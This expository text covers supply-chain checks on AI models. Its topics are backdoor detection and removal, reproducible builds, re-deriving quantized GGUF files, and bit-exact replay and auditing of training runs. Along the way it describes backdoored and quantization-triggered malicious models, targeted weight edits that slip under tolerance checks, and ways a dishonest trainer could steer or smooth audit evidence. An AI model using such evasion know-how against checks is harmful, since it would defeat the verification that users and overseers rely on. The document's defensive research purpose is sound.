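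A user who has downloaded a model can also inspect its weights, and might notice the part that checks signatures. The other result covers testers who can see the weights and the training data, but only for certain simple models that learn from randomly chosen features, not for large language models. It assumes that a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) is too hard to solve in practice. Neither result means that ordinary backdoors are undetectable, and TrojAI's teams found many of them.

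One response is to remove backdoors without trying to find them. Reese and colleagues credit work by Goldwasser and others with evidence that this could be practical. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, prove that it is possible when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. The idea is easiest to see for a linear function f. To compute f(x), the user picks a random r, asks the model for f(x + r) and f(r), and subtracts:

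f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

Even if the input x contains a trigger, the model receives only two random-looking inputs, so the backdoor is very unlikely to activate. This works because the correct answer for one input can be worked out from the answers for others. Nobody has shown that the tasks people give language models have this property.

Practical methods offer no such guarantee. Selective Amnesia, a TrojAI method, retrains a model on random labels until it loses both its original task and any backdoor, then teaches it the task again from a small set of correct examples. Another team's method corrects a model's internal activity as it runs, and in a test on street-sign classifiers it reduced the success rate of triggers to 7% while accuracy on clean images stayed at 96%. For language models, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a form of adversarial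 training that improved removal without knowledge of the trigger. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal unsolved, because a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains.

A model cleaned by retraining also has a new digest, so it would need a new signature and a new test from Harrow.

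## Reproducible builds and the re-derivation of quantized models

Harrow can only run the model and watch what it does. An outsider can also recompute an artifact from its stated inputs and compare the result with what the publisher released. Free-software developers have worked on this approach, called reproducible builds, for more than a decade. Few people could afford to retrain a large model, but many run quantized copies, and an ordinary computer can repeat the quantization.

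### Rebuilding software and comparing digests

Anyone can read the source code of free software, but most people install executables that somebody else compiled from it. Levsen (2026), who works on reproducibility for Debian, a large Linux distribution, points out in *reproduce.debian.net* that not even the people who do the compiling really know how closely the executables match the source.

Reproducible Builds' *Definitions* calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make bit-for-bit identical copies. The environment includes the compiler, the libraries and their versions, and the settings. Several parties can then build the package on their own machines and compare digests. An attacker who controls one machine would have to break into the others as well, or the digests would differ.

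Honest builds often differ too. Suppose a user fetches the source of Larkfield's invoice skill and packs it exactly as Larkfield did, but gets a file with digest b802 instead of 4d90. Nobody has tampered with anything. The zip format stores the time at which each file last changed, and the user's copies have today's date. Differences of this kind have standard remedies:

| What differs | Why it changes the output | Remedy |
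|---|---|---|
| Time of the build | Many tools write the current date into their output | Give every tool the same fixed date |
| Folder where the build runs | Compilers often save the path of the source files | Build in a folder with an agreed name, or remove the path |
| Order of files | Two disks may list the same files in a different order | Sort the list first |
| Compiler version | Another version may produce other instructions | Record the version so that others can install it |

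Dates cause the most trouble when reproducing a build. Reproducible Builds' *Timestamps* describes SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a setting that stores a date as the number of seconds since 1970. Tools that support it use that date instead of the current time. For tools that don't, developers can overwrite the dates afterwards or run the tool with a fake clock. A fake clock is risky because it can break builds that measure elapsed time, as happened with Tor Browser.

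Reproducible Builds' *Recording the build environment* gives the general rule that each part of the environment should either have no effect on the output or be recorded. Debian records the environment in "buildinfo" files, which are usually signed. According to the Debian wiki, these files list the installed packages, build tools and processor type so that someone else can recreate the system.

Debian has a separate test for each half of this rule. One service reads the buildinfo file of every package that Debian distributes, recreates the environment and rebuilds the package. In May 2026, Levsen reported that this service had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the release that Debian is preparing. The other test builds each package twice in deliberately different environments to find out which differences still affect the result. Reproducible Builds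 reports a rate of 95.4% for this test, or 36,485 packages. A further 3.3% built successfully but gave different results, and most of the rest did not build at all.

Reaching these rates took years of work on individual packages. Reproducible Builds (2026) summarises a study of Nix, a system designed to recreate old build environments. The researchers could rebuild almost all of its old packages, but in the early years far fewer came out identical. The share that came out identical rose to as much as 93% in 2024.

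In May, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian's software now keeps a new package out of the coming release if nobody can reproduce it, and blocks an update that makes a reproducible package unreproducible. The release team allows exceptions, and older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now.

Users can make the same demand with repro-threshold, a tool that installs a Debian package only if enough independent rebuilders have provided signed confirmation that they reproduced it. Levsen urges other people to run rebuilders, so that users don't have to put all their trust in one person.

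### What a match proves

If the digests match, the published package is what this source code produces with these tools and instructions, and the user no longer has to take the publisher's word for it. The match does not show that the source code is safe. In the Red Hat attack, the malicious code was in the repository, so anyone rebuilding the packages would have reproduced the malicious versions.

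SLSA's *Frequently asked questions* adds that the rebuilders must be independent. If they all run pipeline software with the same security hole, or all use the same tampered compiler, one attacker can compromise them all. DevGuard, a software-security project, reduces the risk from shared pipeline software by building its packages both on GitHub and on separately hosted infrastructure, then comparing the digests.

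Closed software is harder to check in this way because the rebuilders need the source. According to SLSA, many companies would find it unacceptable to give outsiders that access, and setting up several independent rebuilders of their own would probably be too expensive. A model publisher that keeps its training data secret is in a similar position. But if it publishes the trained weights, outsiders can still check the models that other people derive from them.

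### Who made the file that people run

Larkfield's model might take up 14 GB at full precision, which is too much for many laptops. A copy with about four bits per weight takes up roughly a third of that. Such copies usually come in GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a free program that runs language models on personal computers. Volunteers with no connection to the model's developer often make these copies.

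Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined whether outsiders can check this step. They write the quantized file as

Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where T is the quantization program and the inputs are as follows:

| Symbol | Input | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| W | Source weights | The full-precision model, usually at 16 bits per weight |
| θ | Recipe | The number format for each part of the model |
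| C | Calibration data | A file, the "imatrix", with statistics on how much each weight matters when the model reads sample text |
| M | Other components | The tokenizer, the chat template (which arranges a conversation into the form the model expects) and descriptive metadata |
| E | Environment | The version of the quantizer, its compiler, the processor type and the arithmetic settings |

The program divides the weights into small blocks. In a simple four-bit format, each weight in a block becomes a whole number from 0 to 15, its code, and the whole block shares one scale. To read a weight back, the computer multiplies:

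weight ≈ scale × code

With a scale of 0.020, a weight of 0.137 gets the code 7 (0.137 / 0.020 = 6.85, rounded) and reads back as 0.140. Another scale would reduce the error for some weights in the block and increase it for others, so the program searches for the scale with the smallest total error. If it has an imatrix, it counts errors in important weights more heavily.

Suppose Larkfield signs the weights W, and Dunmore, an invented volunteer, quantizes them and signs the result, Q. A user can verify both signatures, but neither shows that Q was made from W. Larkfield never saw Q, and Dunmore's signature would be just as valid if Dunmore had added a backdoor to Q. A provenance record that names W as the input would only be Dunmore's claim. To check whether Q came from W, someone has to rerun the quantization and compare the digest of the output with that of Q.

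### What popular repositories disclose

Liu and Tsai first asked how often publishers disclose enough for anyone to do this. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no GGUF weight file, which left 198 repositories from 61 publishers. They chose one file from each, if possible in Q4_K_M, a common four-bit format, then read its header and searched the model card.

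| What an outsider would need | Repositories that supply it |
|---|---|
| The source weights and any calibration file | 148, or 111 if the weights must be in the same repository |
| The release of llama.cpp that made the file | 19, all on the model card |
| The compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | 0 |
| All of these | 0 |

The figure of 148 is an upper limit. It includes every repository whose named base model has public weights, but for a fine-tuned model those may be the weights from before fine-tuning.

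The count of zero shows how little publishers disclose, but it doesn't mean their files are impossible to reproduce. GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so a file could have met the third requirement only through its model card. An outsider could still try likely environments until a digest matched, which worked for at least three of the 198 files. For 44 files in other formats, the study doesn't establish that the environment matters at all.

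### Repeating the quantization

Liu and Tsai then tried re-deriving quantized files from four repositories by one publisher, bartowski, who discloses more than most. Each repository holds the source weights and the imatrix, and its card names the llama.cpp release. For each repository, they re-derived one file in Q4_K_M and one in Q8_0, an eight-bit format. They did this on x86, the processor family in most PCs, and on arm64, the family in current Macs.

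They compared the files tensor by tensor (a tensor is one of the arrays in which a model stores its weights) and left out the metadata, where the quantizer writes the path to the imatrix on the publisher's disk. That path would have kept the whole-file digests from matching, just as an embedded build path does for software packages.

The table gives the number of matching tensors. "Setting" means a compiler option for arithmetic, which the x86 builds of the newer release did not need.

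| File | Tensors | x86, card alone | x86, plus recipe | arm64, plus recipe | arm64, plus recipe and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
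| Qwen3.5-2B, Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

From the card alone, only one of the eight files matched, and it was not a Q4_K_M file. With the recipe and the right setting, seven matched on x86 and five on arm64.

The recipe was missing because "Q4_K_M" is the name of a preset, and the publisher had departed from it. In the Qwen3.5 models, some tensors stayed at 32 bits and others got five, six or eight bits instead of what the preset specifies. The model card doesn't mention this, but an outsider can copy the format of every tensor from the header of the published file. The outsider then accepts the publisher's choice of formats and checks only whether those formats produce the published numbers. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai repeated the exercise on x86 with all 23 formats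 that the publisher offers. All 23 matched when they used the recipe, and none matched when they used only the format's name.

The file that never matched, Qwen2.5-7B in Q4_K_M, came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapted the quantizer to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Six builds failed to reproduce the file, and the closest matched 170 of its 339 tensors. This is not evidence that the publisher did anything wrong, because in a pilot with another model from the same release, four honest rebuilds produced three different files, none of which matched the published one.

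The trials are a small and favourable sample, and nobody has tried re-deriving the models in most of the 198 repositories. The only model from another family, IBM's Granite, came from the same publisher. Its Q4_K_M version matched in 263 of 363 tensors without the recipe and in all 363 with it.

### A rounding difference that changes the weights

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so they have to round. To compute a × b + c, a processor can round the product, add c and round again. Many processors can also do both steps as one operation, called a fused multiply-add, and round only at the end. The two methods can give different answers. For example, if a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60, the exact product is 5.6088. With three significant digits, rounding the product to 5.61 before adding c gives 0.01, while a fused multiply-add gives 0.0088.

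Rounding twice: 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01

Rounding once: 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088

The compiler decides whether a program uses fused operations. For the newer releases in the study, the default build used them on arm64 but not on x86. The difference is harmless in most programs. But in the search for a block's scale, two candidates may have almost the same error, and a tiny change can decide which one is chosen. A different scale changes the codes of some weights in the block.

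Liu and Tsai measured this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On one machine, with one build of the program, each of 16 configurations gave the same digest in all ten runs. The default x86 and arm64 builds produced different files for three of the four formats tested. Only Q8_0 matched, because it involves no search for a scale.

The compiler flag -ffp-contract=off fixes the problem by forbidding the fused operation. With the flag set, both machines produced identical output for all four formats. The developer of ggufpacker, a tool that packages quantization recipes, had already reported the problem and proposed adding the flag to llama.cpp in July 2026. The proposal was still open in September.

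The flag does not seem to reduce the model's quality. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 10.750 with the flag and 10.744 without it, a difference of 0.06% that is within the margin of error. The researchers tested only one model in one format on one collection of text, so other models could behave differently, though nothing in the mechanism suggests a large effect.

A timestamp can be overwritten because the program doesn't need it. In a quantized model, the bytes that differ are the weights themselves, so they can't be overwritten in the same way. Publishers and rebuilders have to use the same setting, or the publisher has to record which one it used.

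The flag also leaves some differences. On arm64, the Q8_0 files of the two smallest models still had one tensor that didn't match. The two processor types had stored different codes for blocks in which every weight was zero. Any code multiplied by a scale of zero gives zero, so the two files describe the same weights. Their digests still differ, and a verifier who saw only the digests could not tell this harmless case from tampering.

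### The calibration file that nobody could recompute

In all these trials, Liu and Tsai used the publisher's imatrix. For the smallest model, they also tried to recreate it using the model's source weights, the sample text linked from its card and the stated release. The new file had the same structure, with 186 entries and the right token count in each, but none of the entries had identical values. They typically differed by about one part in 18,000.

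When they quantized the model with their own imatrix, in the setup that had otherwise reproduced the file exactly, 141 of the 335 tensors changed. The compiler flag made no difference to the imatrix on arm64. The x86 and arm64 results differed from each other and from the publisher's, which suggests that the publisher used some other kind of hardware, perhaps a GPU.

An outsider therefore needs the publisher's own imatrix, and the publisher should sign its digest along with those of the other inputs. The outsider can then confirm that Dunmore used this imatrix, but not that it came from the stated text.

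The researchers had more success reproducing the step before quantization, in which somebody converts the model from the format the developer usually releases to a 16-bit GGUF file. For one repository, they repeated this conversion from the developer's release and got a file that matched the published one bit for bit. If that holds more widely, outsiders could trace a quantized file back to the weights that the developer signed.

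### Why close is not good enough

Since rebuilds can differ slightly even without tampering, a verifier might accept any file that is close enough. Sharif's draft standard allows this with an error tolerance for each layer of a quantized model. Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering a tolerance would let through.

They expressed each change in a weight as a fraction of σ, the standard deviation of the weights in its tensor. In the Q4_K_M file, the arm64 builds with and without the flag differed in 0.22% of the weights, with a median change of 0.014σ. Deliberate tampering that moved randomly chosen codes up or down by one produced a median change of about 0.27σ, some 20 times as large. Counting the changes above 0.1σ therefore distinguishes tampering from build differences fairly well.

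The method fails when tampering affects too few weights to be distinguished from the normal differences between honest builds. A verifier who knew which two environments were involved could reliably detect tampering once it affected between 0.02% and 0.1% of the weights, depending on the pair. A verifier who didn't know had to allow for the pair whose honest builds differed most, which raised the detection threshold to about 0.2%. In this model, up to about two million weights could then be altered without being reliably detected.

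Those figures are for edits in random places. An attacker can instead choose weights that change very little when their code moves by one. The model had about 4.7 million such weights, and none of the statistics the researchers tried detected changes to them. Untargeted edits of this kind do little harm, but the researchers also made small targeted edits, none above the threshold, that made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The targeted edits changed the model's answer on two of the three prompts they tried, and again no statistic detected them.

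A handful of altered completions falls far short of a working backdoor, but the repair in Mendoza-Smith's experiment carried its second behaviour in only 0.016% of a model's weights. Those changes were different in kind and might have been large enough to notice. Even so, the result is some evidence that an attacker may not need to alter two million weights.

An exact comparison avoids the problem, because changing a single code changes the digest, however small the effect on the weight. It works only if honest rebuilders all get the same file, which is the practical reason for standardizing the compiler flag. If they can get a few different files, a verifier could accept any of those files, but someone would have to know the full set. In the pilot with the older release, the published file was not among the three results the researchers had found.

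### Checking only a sample

Re-deriving a whole model takes time and disk space, so a verifier might prefer to recompute a few randomly chosen blocks. The publisher would sign a Merkle root over all the blocks of Q, and the verifier would request some of them and check that each exactly matches its recomputed version. The chance of detecting an alteration depends on how much of the file it affects.

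Suppose the file has 1,000 units and 10 of them are altered. A random check misses the altered ones with probability 0.99. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, the calculation Harrow used for clean tests gives the number of independent checks, k:

0.99ᵏ ≤ 0.05

k ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

so 299 checks are enough. A verifier who never checks the same unit twice does a little better. The probability of finding an altered unit is then

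P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where N is the number of units, m the number altered and C(n, k) the number of ways to choose k units from n. With N = 1,000 and m = 10, this reaches 95% at 258 checks.

The number of checks rises as the tampering becomes rarer:

| Altered units out of 1,000 | Different units to check for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 10 | 258 |
| 1 | 950 |

Liu and Tsai consider a model with seven billion parameters, which has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 blocks are altered, about 810,000 checks are enough. These cover only 3% of the file, but each checked block comes with about 25 digests to prove that it belongs under the signed root, and the digests add up to as much as 0.65 GB. The verifier also needs the source weights for each checked block. If Larkfield has signed a single digest for the whole of W, the verifier must download all 14 GB and hash them to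 confirm that those weights are genuine, and might as well then repeat the whole quantization.

Most users would not have to do this themselves. In the arrangement Liu and Tsai recommend, Dunmore signs a manifest of everything that went into Q: the digest of W, the recipe, the calibration file, the environment and the other components. Independent rebuilders repeat the quantization and record in a transparency log whether their result matched. A user checks the log before running the file. One honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false claim, if honest results are always identical. SLSA's provenance format already has fields that could hold all these inputs, but it doesn't require anyone to fill them in for a quantized model.

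### What an exact match would still miss

An exact match shows that Dunmore performed the stated steps on the stated inputs. If one of the inputs is harmful, the rebuilders reproduce the harm:

| What is wrong | Result of re-derivation |
|---|---|
| Dunmore altered some weights while making Q | Mismatch |
| Dunmore chose a calibration file that damages the model | Match |
| The chat template contains hidden instructions | Match |
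| Larkfield's source weights contain a backdoor | Match |

The source weights are the most serious gap, and one type of attack on them is specific to quantization. In *Mind the Gap* (2025), which Liu and Tsai cite, Egashira and colleagues prepared models that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once quantized to GGUF. The person who quantizes them can be honest, and no comparison of Q with W could reveal the attack, because Q is exactly what W should produce. Liu and Tsai ran the published code once on a very small model and did not get a working attack, so they offer no evidence of their own about how well it works.

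If Harrow had examined only the full-precision model, its clean result would be accurate, but the quantized copy could still be dangerous. Harrow would have to test Q as well.

Other researchers have proposed defences that round the weights differently during quantization, so that the hidden behaviour doesn't appear. A file made this way would not match a standard re-derivation, so Dunmore would have to describe the defence in the recipe precisely enough for the rebuilders to repeat it.

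Liu and Tsai studied only quantization with llama.cpp on CPUs. Other popular methods run on GPUs and may not give identical results. For those, they suggest trusted hardware, but users would then have to trust its maker. Either approach traces the quantized model back only as far as W. To check W in the same way, an outsider would have to repeat Larkfield's training run on GPUs that may round the same sum differently from one run to the next.

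## Whether a training run can be repeated bit for bit

If Larkfield published its data, code and settings, an outsider with enough GPUs could run the training again and compare the result's digest with W's. The digests would almost certainly differ, even if Larkfield had been honest, because the two sets of machines would round some sums differently and the differences would grow during training.

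Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, distinguish determinism from reproducibility, which people often confuse. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine with the same software, and reproducible if it gives the same result, bit for bit, on different kinds of hardware. Most machine-learning frameworks offer a deterministic mode, which helps Larkfield repeat its own work, but an outsider with other machines needs reproducibility.

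### What has to stay the same

| What must match | Why it matters | How to make it match |
|---|---|---|
| Data and their order | Each batch changes the weights that the next batch acts on | Derive the order from a published seed, whatever the number of GPUs |
| Code, settings and library versions | Another version may do the same sum in another order | Record the exact versions |
| Random numbers | The starting weights depend on them, and one seed gives different numbers on different chips | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
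| Hardware | Chips divide long sums in different ways | Use operations that fix the order on every chip |
| Parallel layout | The number of GPUs affects how they combine their results | Fix the order of combination |
| Restarts | The weights alone don't determine the next step | Save the complete state |
| Human interventions | Staff may change a setting or skip bad data | Log every intervention |
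| Sampled answers and feedback, in post-training | The model learns from its own answers and their scores | Save them, or regenerate them exactly |

According to *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a checkpoint used to restart training must include, besides the weights, the running averages kept by the optimiser (the part of the program that decides how to change the weights), the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the position in the data. Without these, the restarted run can appear normal while following a different path from the original.

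An auditor can replay an automatic rule, but can repeat a staff member's decision only if somebody recorded it. During OPEN-1B's training, the program automatically skipped five steps whenever the signal for changing the weights was unusually strong, which happened twice. *Reversible Foundations* (Shravan, 2026) describes growing a small model in four stages into one with about 120 billion parameters. Shravan abandoned a procedure that had worked in small experiments but failed at the largest size, and some records of the training sessions never reached durable storage. That training probably cannot be repeated exactly.

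Reinforcement learning during post-training adds another difficulty. The model writes answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If a rounding difference changes one word of an answer, the rest of the answer can change too, which can change the score and the next update. Human graders might also give different grades if asked again. If the developer saves the answers and grades, an auditor can use them to repeat the updates. But the auditor has to regenerate the answers exactly to confirm that the model wrote them.

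Repeating a training run bit for bit is becoming easier. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that common software for running models on NVIDIA GPUs is now mostly deterministic, but that an answer can change with the batch size, the number of requests the GPU processes together. The content of the other requests made no difference. An auditor would therefore need either a record of the batch sizes or software whose results don't depend on them. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents such software, in which the program that writes the answers and the program that trains on them produce bit-for-bit identical results.

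### Why the order of additions matters

Most programming languages give these results with ordinary 64-bit numbers:

(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

Computers store numbers in binary, which cannot represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly, and they round after every addition. Grouping the additions differently changes the rounding.

The effect is larger in number formats with fewer bits. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, has no number between 256 and 258, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 a hundred times still gives 256, but adding the hundred ones first and then adding 256 gives 356. GPUs usually keep running sums in a format with more bits, which makes such errors much smaller but does not remove them.

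Training consists largely of long sums. A GPU splits each sum among thousands of threads and combines the partial results. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) explains that software divides this work differently on different GPU models because the number and size of their computing units differ. Results can vary between runs even on the same GPU if its threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

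Each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so a difference in the last digit carries forward. If every step enlarged the difference by 1%, a difference of 10⁻¹⁶ would reach 1 after about 3,700 steps. OPEN-1B's training had 80,957 steps. Real growth is less regular, but Srivastava and colleagues found that the weights of models trained on different GPU types moved steadily further apart, even with the same seed, the same software and deterministic settings.

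### The DataDecide reruns

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (October 2026), Chang, Kuo and colleagues repeated a real pretraining run as closely as ordinary software allows. They chose a model with about a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), from DataDecide, a collection of small language models released with their data and code. They trained it twice more on their own GPUs with its original seed. All 99 tensors of starting weights matched the released run exactly, and the data order had the same digest as the order they had reconstructed for that seed.

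The reruns succeeded by the usual measures, averaging 58.1% and 57.8% on a set of ten benchmarks, compared with 57.9% for the three released models trained on the same data with different seeds. The difference appeared in how the models responded to jailbreaks, which are harmful requests written to get round a model's refusals. The researchers gave every model the same safety training, sent it 3,212 jailbreaks and collected 20 answers to each. For each pair of models, they then correlated how often the two failed to refuse each request, correcting for chance in the sampling. A correlation of 1 means that two models have the same pattern of failures.

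| Pair of models | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Same pretraining run, safety training with different seeds | 0.985 |
| Separate pretraining runs with the same seed | 0.844 |
| Separate pretraining runs with different seeds | 0.814 |

Reusing the same seed made the models only slightly more alike than choosing a new one. Models trained on different data still had an average correlation of 0.779 across the collection.

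DataDecide had not published its settings file, so the researchers rebuilt the settings from the code and may have missed something. A missed setting cannot explain the whole result, because the two reruns used the same settings, hardware and software and still correlated with each other at only 0.851.

Post-training was much more repeatable. When Chang and colleagues repeated it from the same pretrained weights with the same seed, the straight-line distance between the two results, over all the weights, was 6.40. Changing the seed gave a distance of 34.3. They later repeated post-training for twelve models with the work spread differently over the GPUs. The average distance was 8.97, but the models' refusals were statistically indistinguishable. Rounding differences had little effect in this short final stage, but over a whole pretraining run they had nearly as much effect as a new seed.

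The same-seed result comes from three pretraining runs of one small model, and the study measured only refusals. An automated judge labelled the answers and often mistook refusals for compliance. When two of the researchers labelled answers from four models by hand, models from the same pretraining run again agreed more than models from different runs.

If an outsider reran Larkfield's training on ordinary software, neither a different digest nor similar benchmark scores would be evidence of whether Larkfield had cheated. Harrow's test results would not apply to the new model either. In the study, the same type of jailbreak worked best on both models in only 27% of pairs trained on the same data.

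The differences might help in checking a model's provenance. A model's pattern of refusals always identified which of 75 pretraining runs it came from, and 50 randomly chosen requests were enough in 98% of trials. But the researchers changed only the seed of the safety training, so it isn't clear that the pattern would survive ordinary fine-tuning.

### Recording which way to round

Srivastava and colleagues had already found a way for two parties with different GPUs to get identical weights. In their scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run but copies some of the trainer's rounding decisions:

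1. The trainer computes with 64-bit numbers, although the finished model needs only 32 bits.
2. After each intermediate result, such as the output of a layer, the trainer rounds to 32 bits. Differences between GPUs affect mainly the extra digits, so rounding removes most of them.
3. If a value lies near the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, the trainer logs whether it rounded up or down.
4. At regular intervals, the trainer computes the digest of the weights and adds it to a Merkle tree.
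5. The auditor repeats the training on another GPU, follows the log wherever it gives a direction, and compares the root of its own tree with the trainer's.

The log is necessary because rounding alone sometimes enlarges the difference between two results. Suppose both sides round to two decimals, and the trainer's GPU gives 0.12501 where the auditor's gives 0.12499. These round to 0.13 and 0.12, so a difference of 0.00002 grows to 0.01. If the trainer logged "up", the auditor also rounds up to 0.13. But copying every rounding direction would cause a different error. If the trainer has 0.12001 and the auditor has 0.11999, both round to 0.12, but the trainer rounded down, and an auditor who copied that would get 0.11. The trainer therefore logs a direction only for values far enough from the nearest rounded number.

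If the roots differ, a binary search finds the interval where the two runs began to disagree. The two sides compare digests halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, ten comparisons are enough. A judge with little computing power can then rerun that interval to see who was right.

The method gave identical weights across three types of NVIDIA GPU, both in training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million parameters, and in fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. GPT-2's log needed about 20 MB per step after compression, or about 43 GB for one pass through the small dataset used. Almost all of the log was unnecessary, since the auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step.

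A dishonest trainer who knew which GPU the auditor used could steer the result by choosing among the logged roundings. The trainer could select only from models that differ in those few roundings and were trained with the agreed data and settings, so inserting a chosen backdoor would be hard. Srivastava and colleagues consider the risk small but leave a full analysis to future work. They had not adapted the scheme to training across many machines, which every large model needs.

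### Fixing the order on every machine

Later work mostly tried to remove the differences instead of recording them. *Verde* (2025) proposes refereed delegation, in which a client gives the same job to several providers and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement. This works only if honest providers get identical results, so the project includes RepOps, a library that performs common operations in the same order on all supported hardware.

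*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that in September 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published kernels (small programs that run on a GPU) whose results don't change with batch size. The kernels gave identical output in 1,000 runs of an eight-billion-parameter model but cut throughput by about 61.5%. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports a loss of about 20% for matrix multiplication alone.

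The overhead of deterministic training has fallen since. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a large model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes deterministic kernels with minimal overhead, intended to make training reproducible and to make pretraining, post-training and everyday use agree bit for bit. Deterministic training also makes debugging easier, because engineers can repeat the steps when a run suddenly goes wrong. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) cites a guide to bitwise-deterministic pretraining that NVIDIA published in October 2026. A large developer can now plausibly repeat its own training on its own machines, but an outsider may have different machines and usually lacks the data.

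OPEN-1B goes furthest towards letting outsiders check a training run. Gensyn, which builds tools for decentralised training, trained this 1.61-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens in a way that lets anyone replay any step on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. It released the data, the code, a digest for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. To replay a step, the auditor's program does the work of the cluster's 48 GPUs one at a time and adds the results in the same order as the cluster did. When the run restarted after interruptions, it repeated some steps, and Gensyn compared the new digests with the originals.

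Training OPEN-1B took 27.8 days, and the reproducible software ran at about a fifth of the speed of standard software on the same cluster. Computing digests of the model's state took another six seconds per step, when a typical step lasted 28. Gensyn therefore used only a tenth of the training data used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model, and OPEN-1B does worse on most benchmarks. Part of the slowdown comes from unfinished engineering, and Donaghy and colleagues expect to remove most of the overhead of computing digests.

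They also write that a single hash "definitively proves" that the model was trained exactly as declared. A published hash proves nothing until somebody repeats the steps that lead to it. At the cluster's per-GPU speed, one step would take about 22 minutes on a single data-centre GPU, and the whole run about 3.7 years. Gensyn suggests that volunteers share the work. If they divided the steps among themselves, they could cover the run in 80,957 replays, one per step. If each volunteer picked steps at random, they would repeat many of them, and covering the whole run would take about 960,000 replays on average.

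### Checking part of a run

Xia and colleagues designed ReplayAudit to check a training run without repeating all of it. The system is for a client who pays a provider to fine-tune a model with LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The provider records every step, saves complete checkpoints at intervals and seals the records with digests. The auditor then chooses steps at random, restores the nearest earlier checkpoint and replays from there. Because the auditor chooses after the records are sealed, the provider cannot prepare only the steps that will be checked.

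In separate tests, 2,100 steps were identical on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A prototype on a 7B model also detected a false report of an update's size.

Checking a random sample of training steps can easily miss cheating that affects only a few of them. The chance of selecting an altered step follows the same formula as for checking blocks of a quantized file. If an auditor checks ten of 200 steps, the chance is 5% when one step is altered, 23% when five are and 41% when ten are. If one step is altered in a run as long as OPEN-1B's, checking 1,000 steps gives only a 1.2% chance of selecting it. Checking later steps won't reveal the alteration if the provider computed them correctly from the altered weights.

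Xia and colleagues raise the odds of catching tampering by checking unusual steps more often, based on changes in the model's error and the size of each update. This cut audit time by 49% and 67% for two kinds of tampering with the learning rate. It did worse on skipped updates, which rarely looked unusual, and in one comparison took 38% longer than plain random sampling. The provider also supplies the figures used to identify unusual steps, so a careful cheat could try to smooth them.

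*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) adds a check at every training step. A program on the trainer's machine computes a short fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, signs it, and occasionally replays the update. The fingerprint is designed so that altering only a few weights at once changes it. On a model with about two billion parameters, the checks made training take at most 1.19 times as long and use at most 1.11 times the memory.

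Their system is meant to expose undeclared data, which some earlier methods could not do. Those methods rely on a model's tendency to fit recently seen text unusually well, which can confirm that declared documents were in the training data but can't rule out others. In the fast version of the system, the guarantee depends on the large assumption that the trainer can't reverse-engineer or imitate the signing program, which is disguised code on a machine the trainer controls.

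Proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, is an older form of partial replay. The trainer saves checkpoints and a list of the data used between them, and the verifier repeats selected intervals, preferring those with large updates. Because honest reruns differ, the verifier accepts a result that is close enough to the saved checkpoint. Srivastava and colleagues cite several papers, including Thudi and colleagues (2022) and Fang and colleagues (2023), that showed how a trainer could forge such evidence. As with quantized files, an attacker can exploit any tolerance wide enough to allow honest differences. Storage is also a problem, since saving GPT-2's weights at every step takes 2.78 GB each time.

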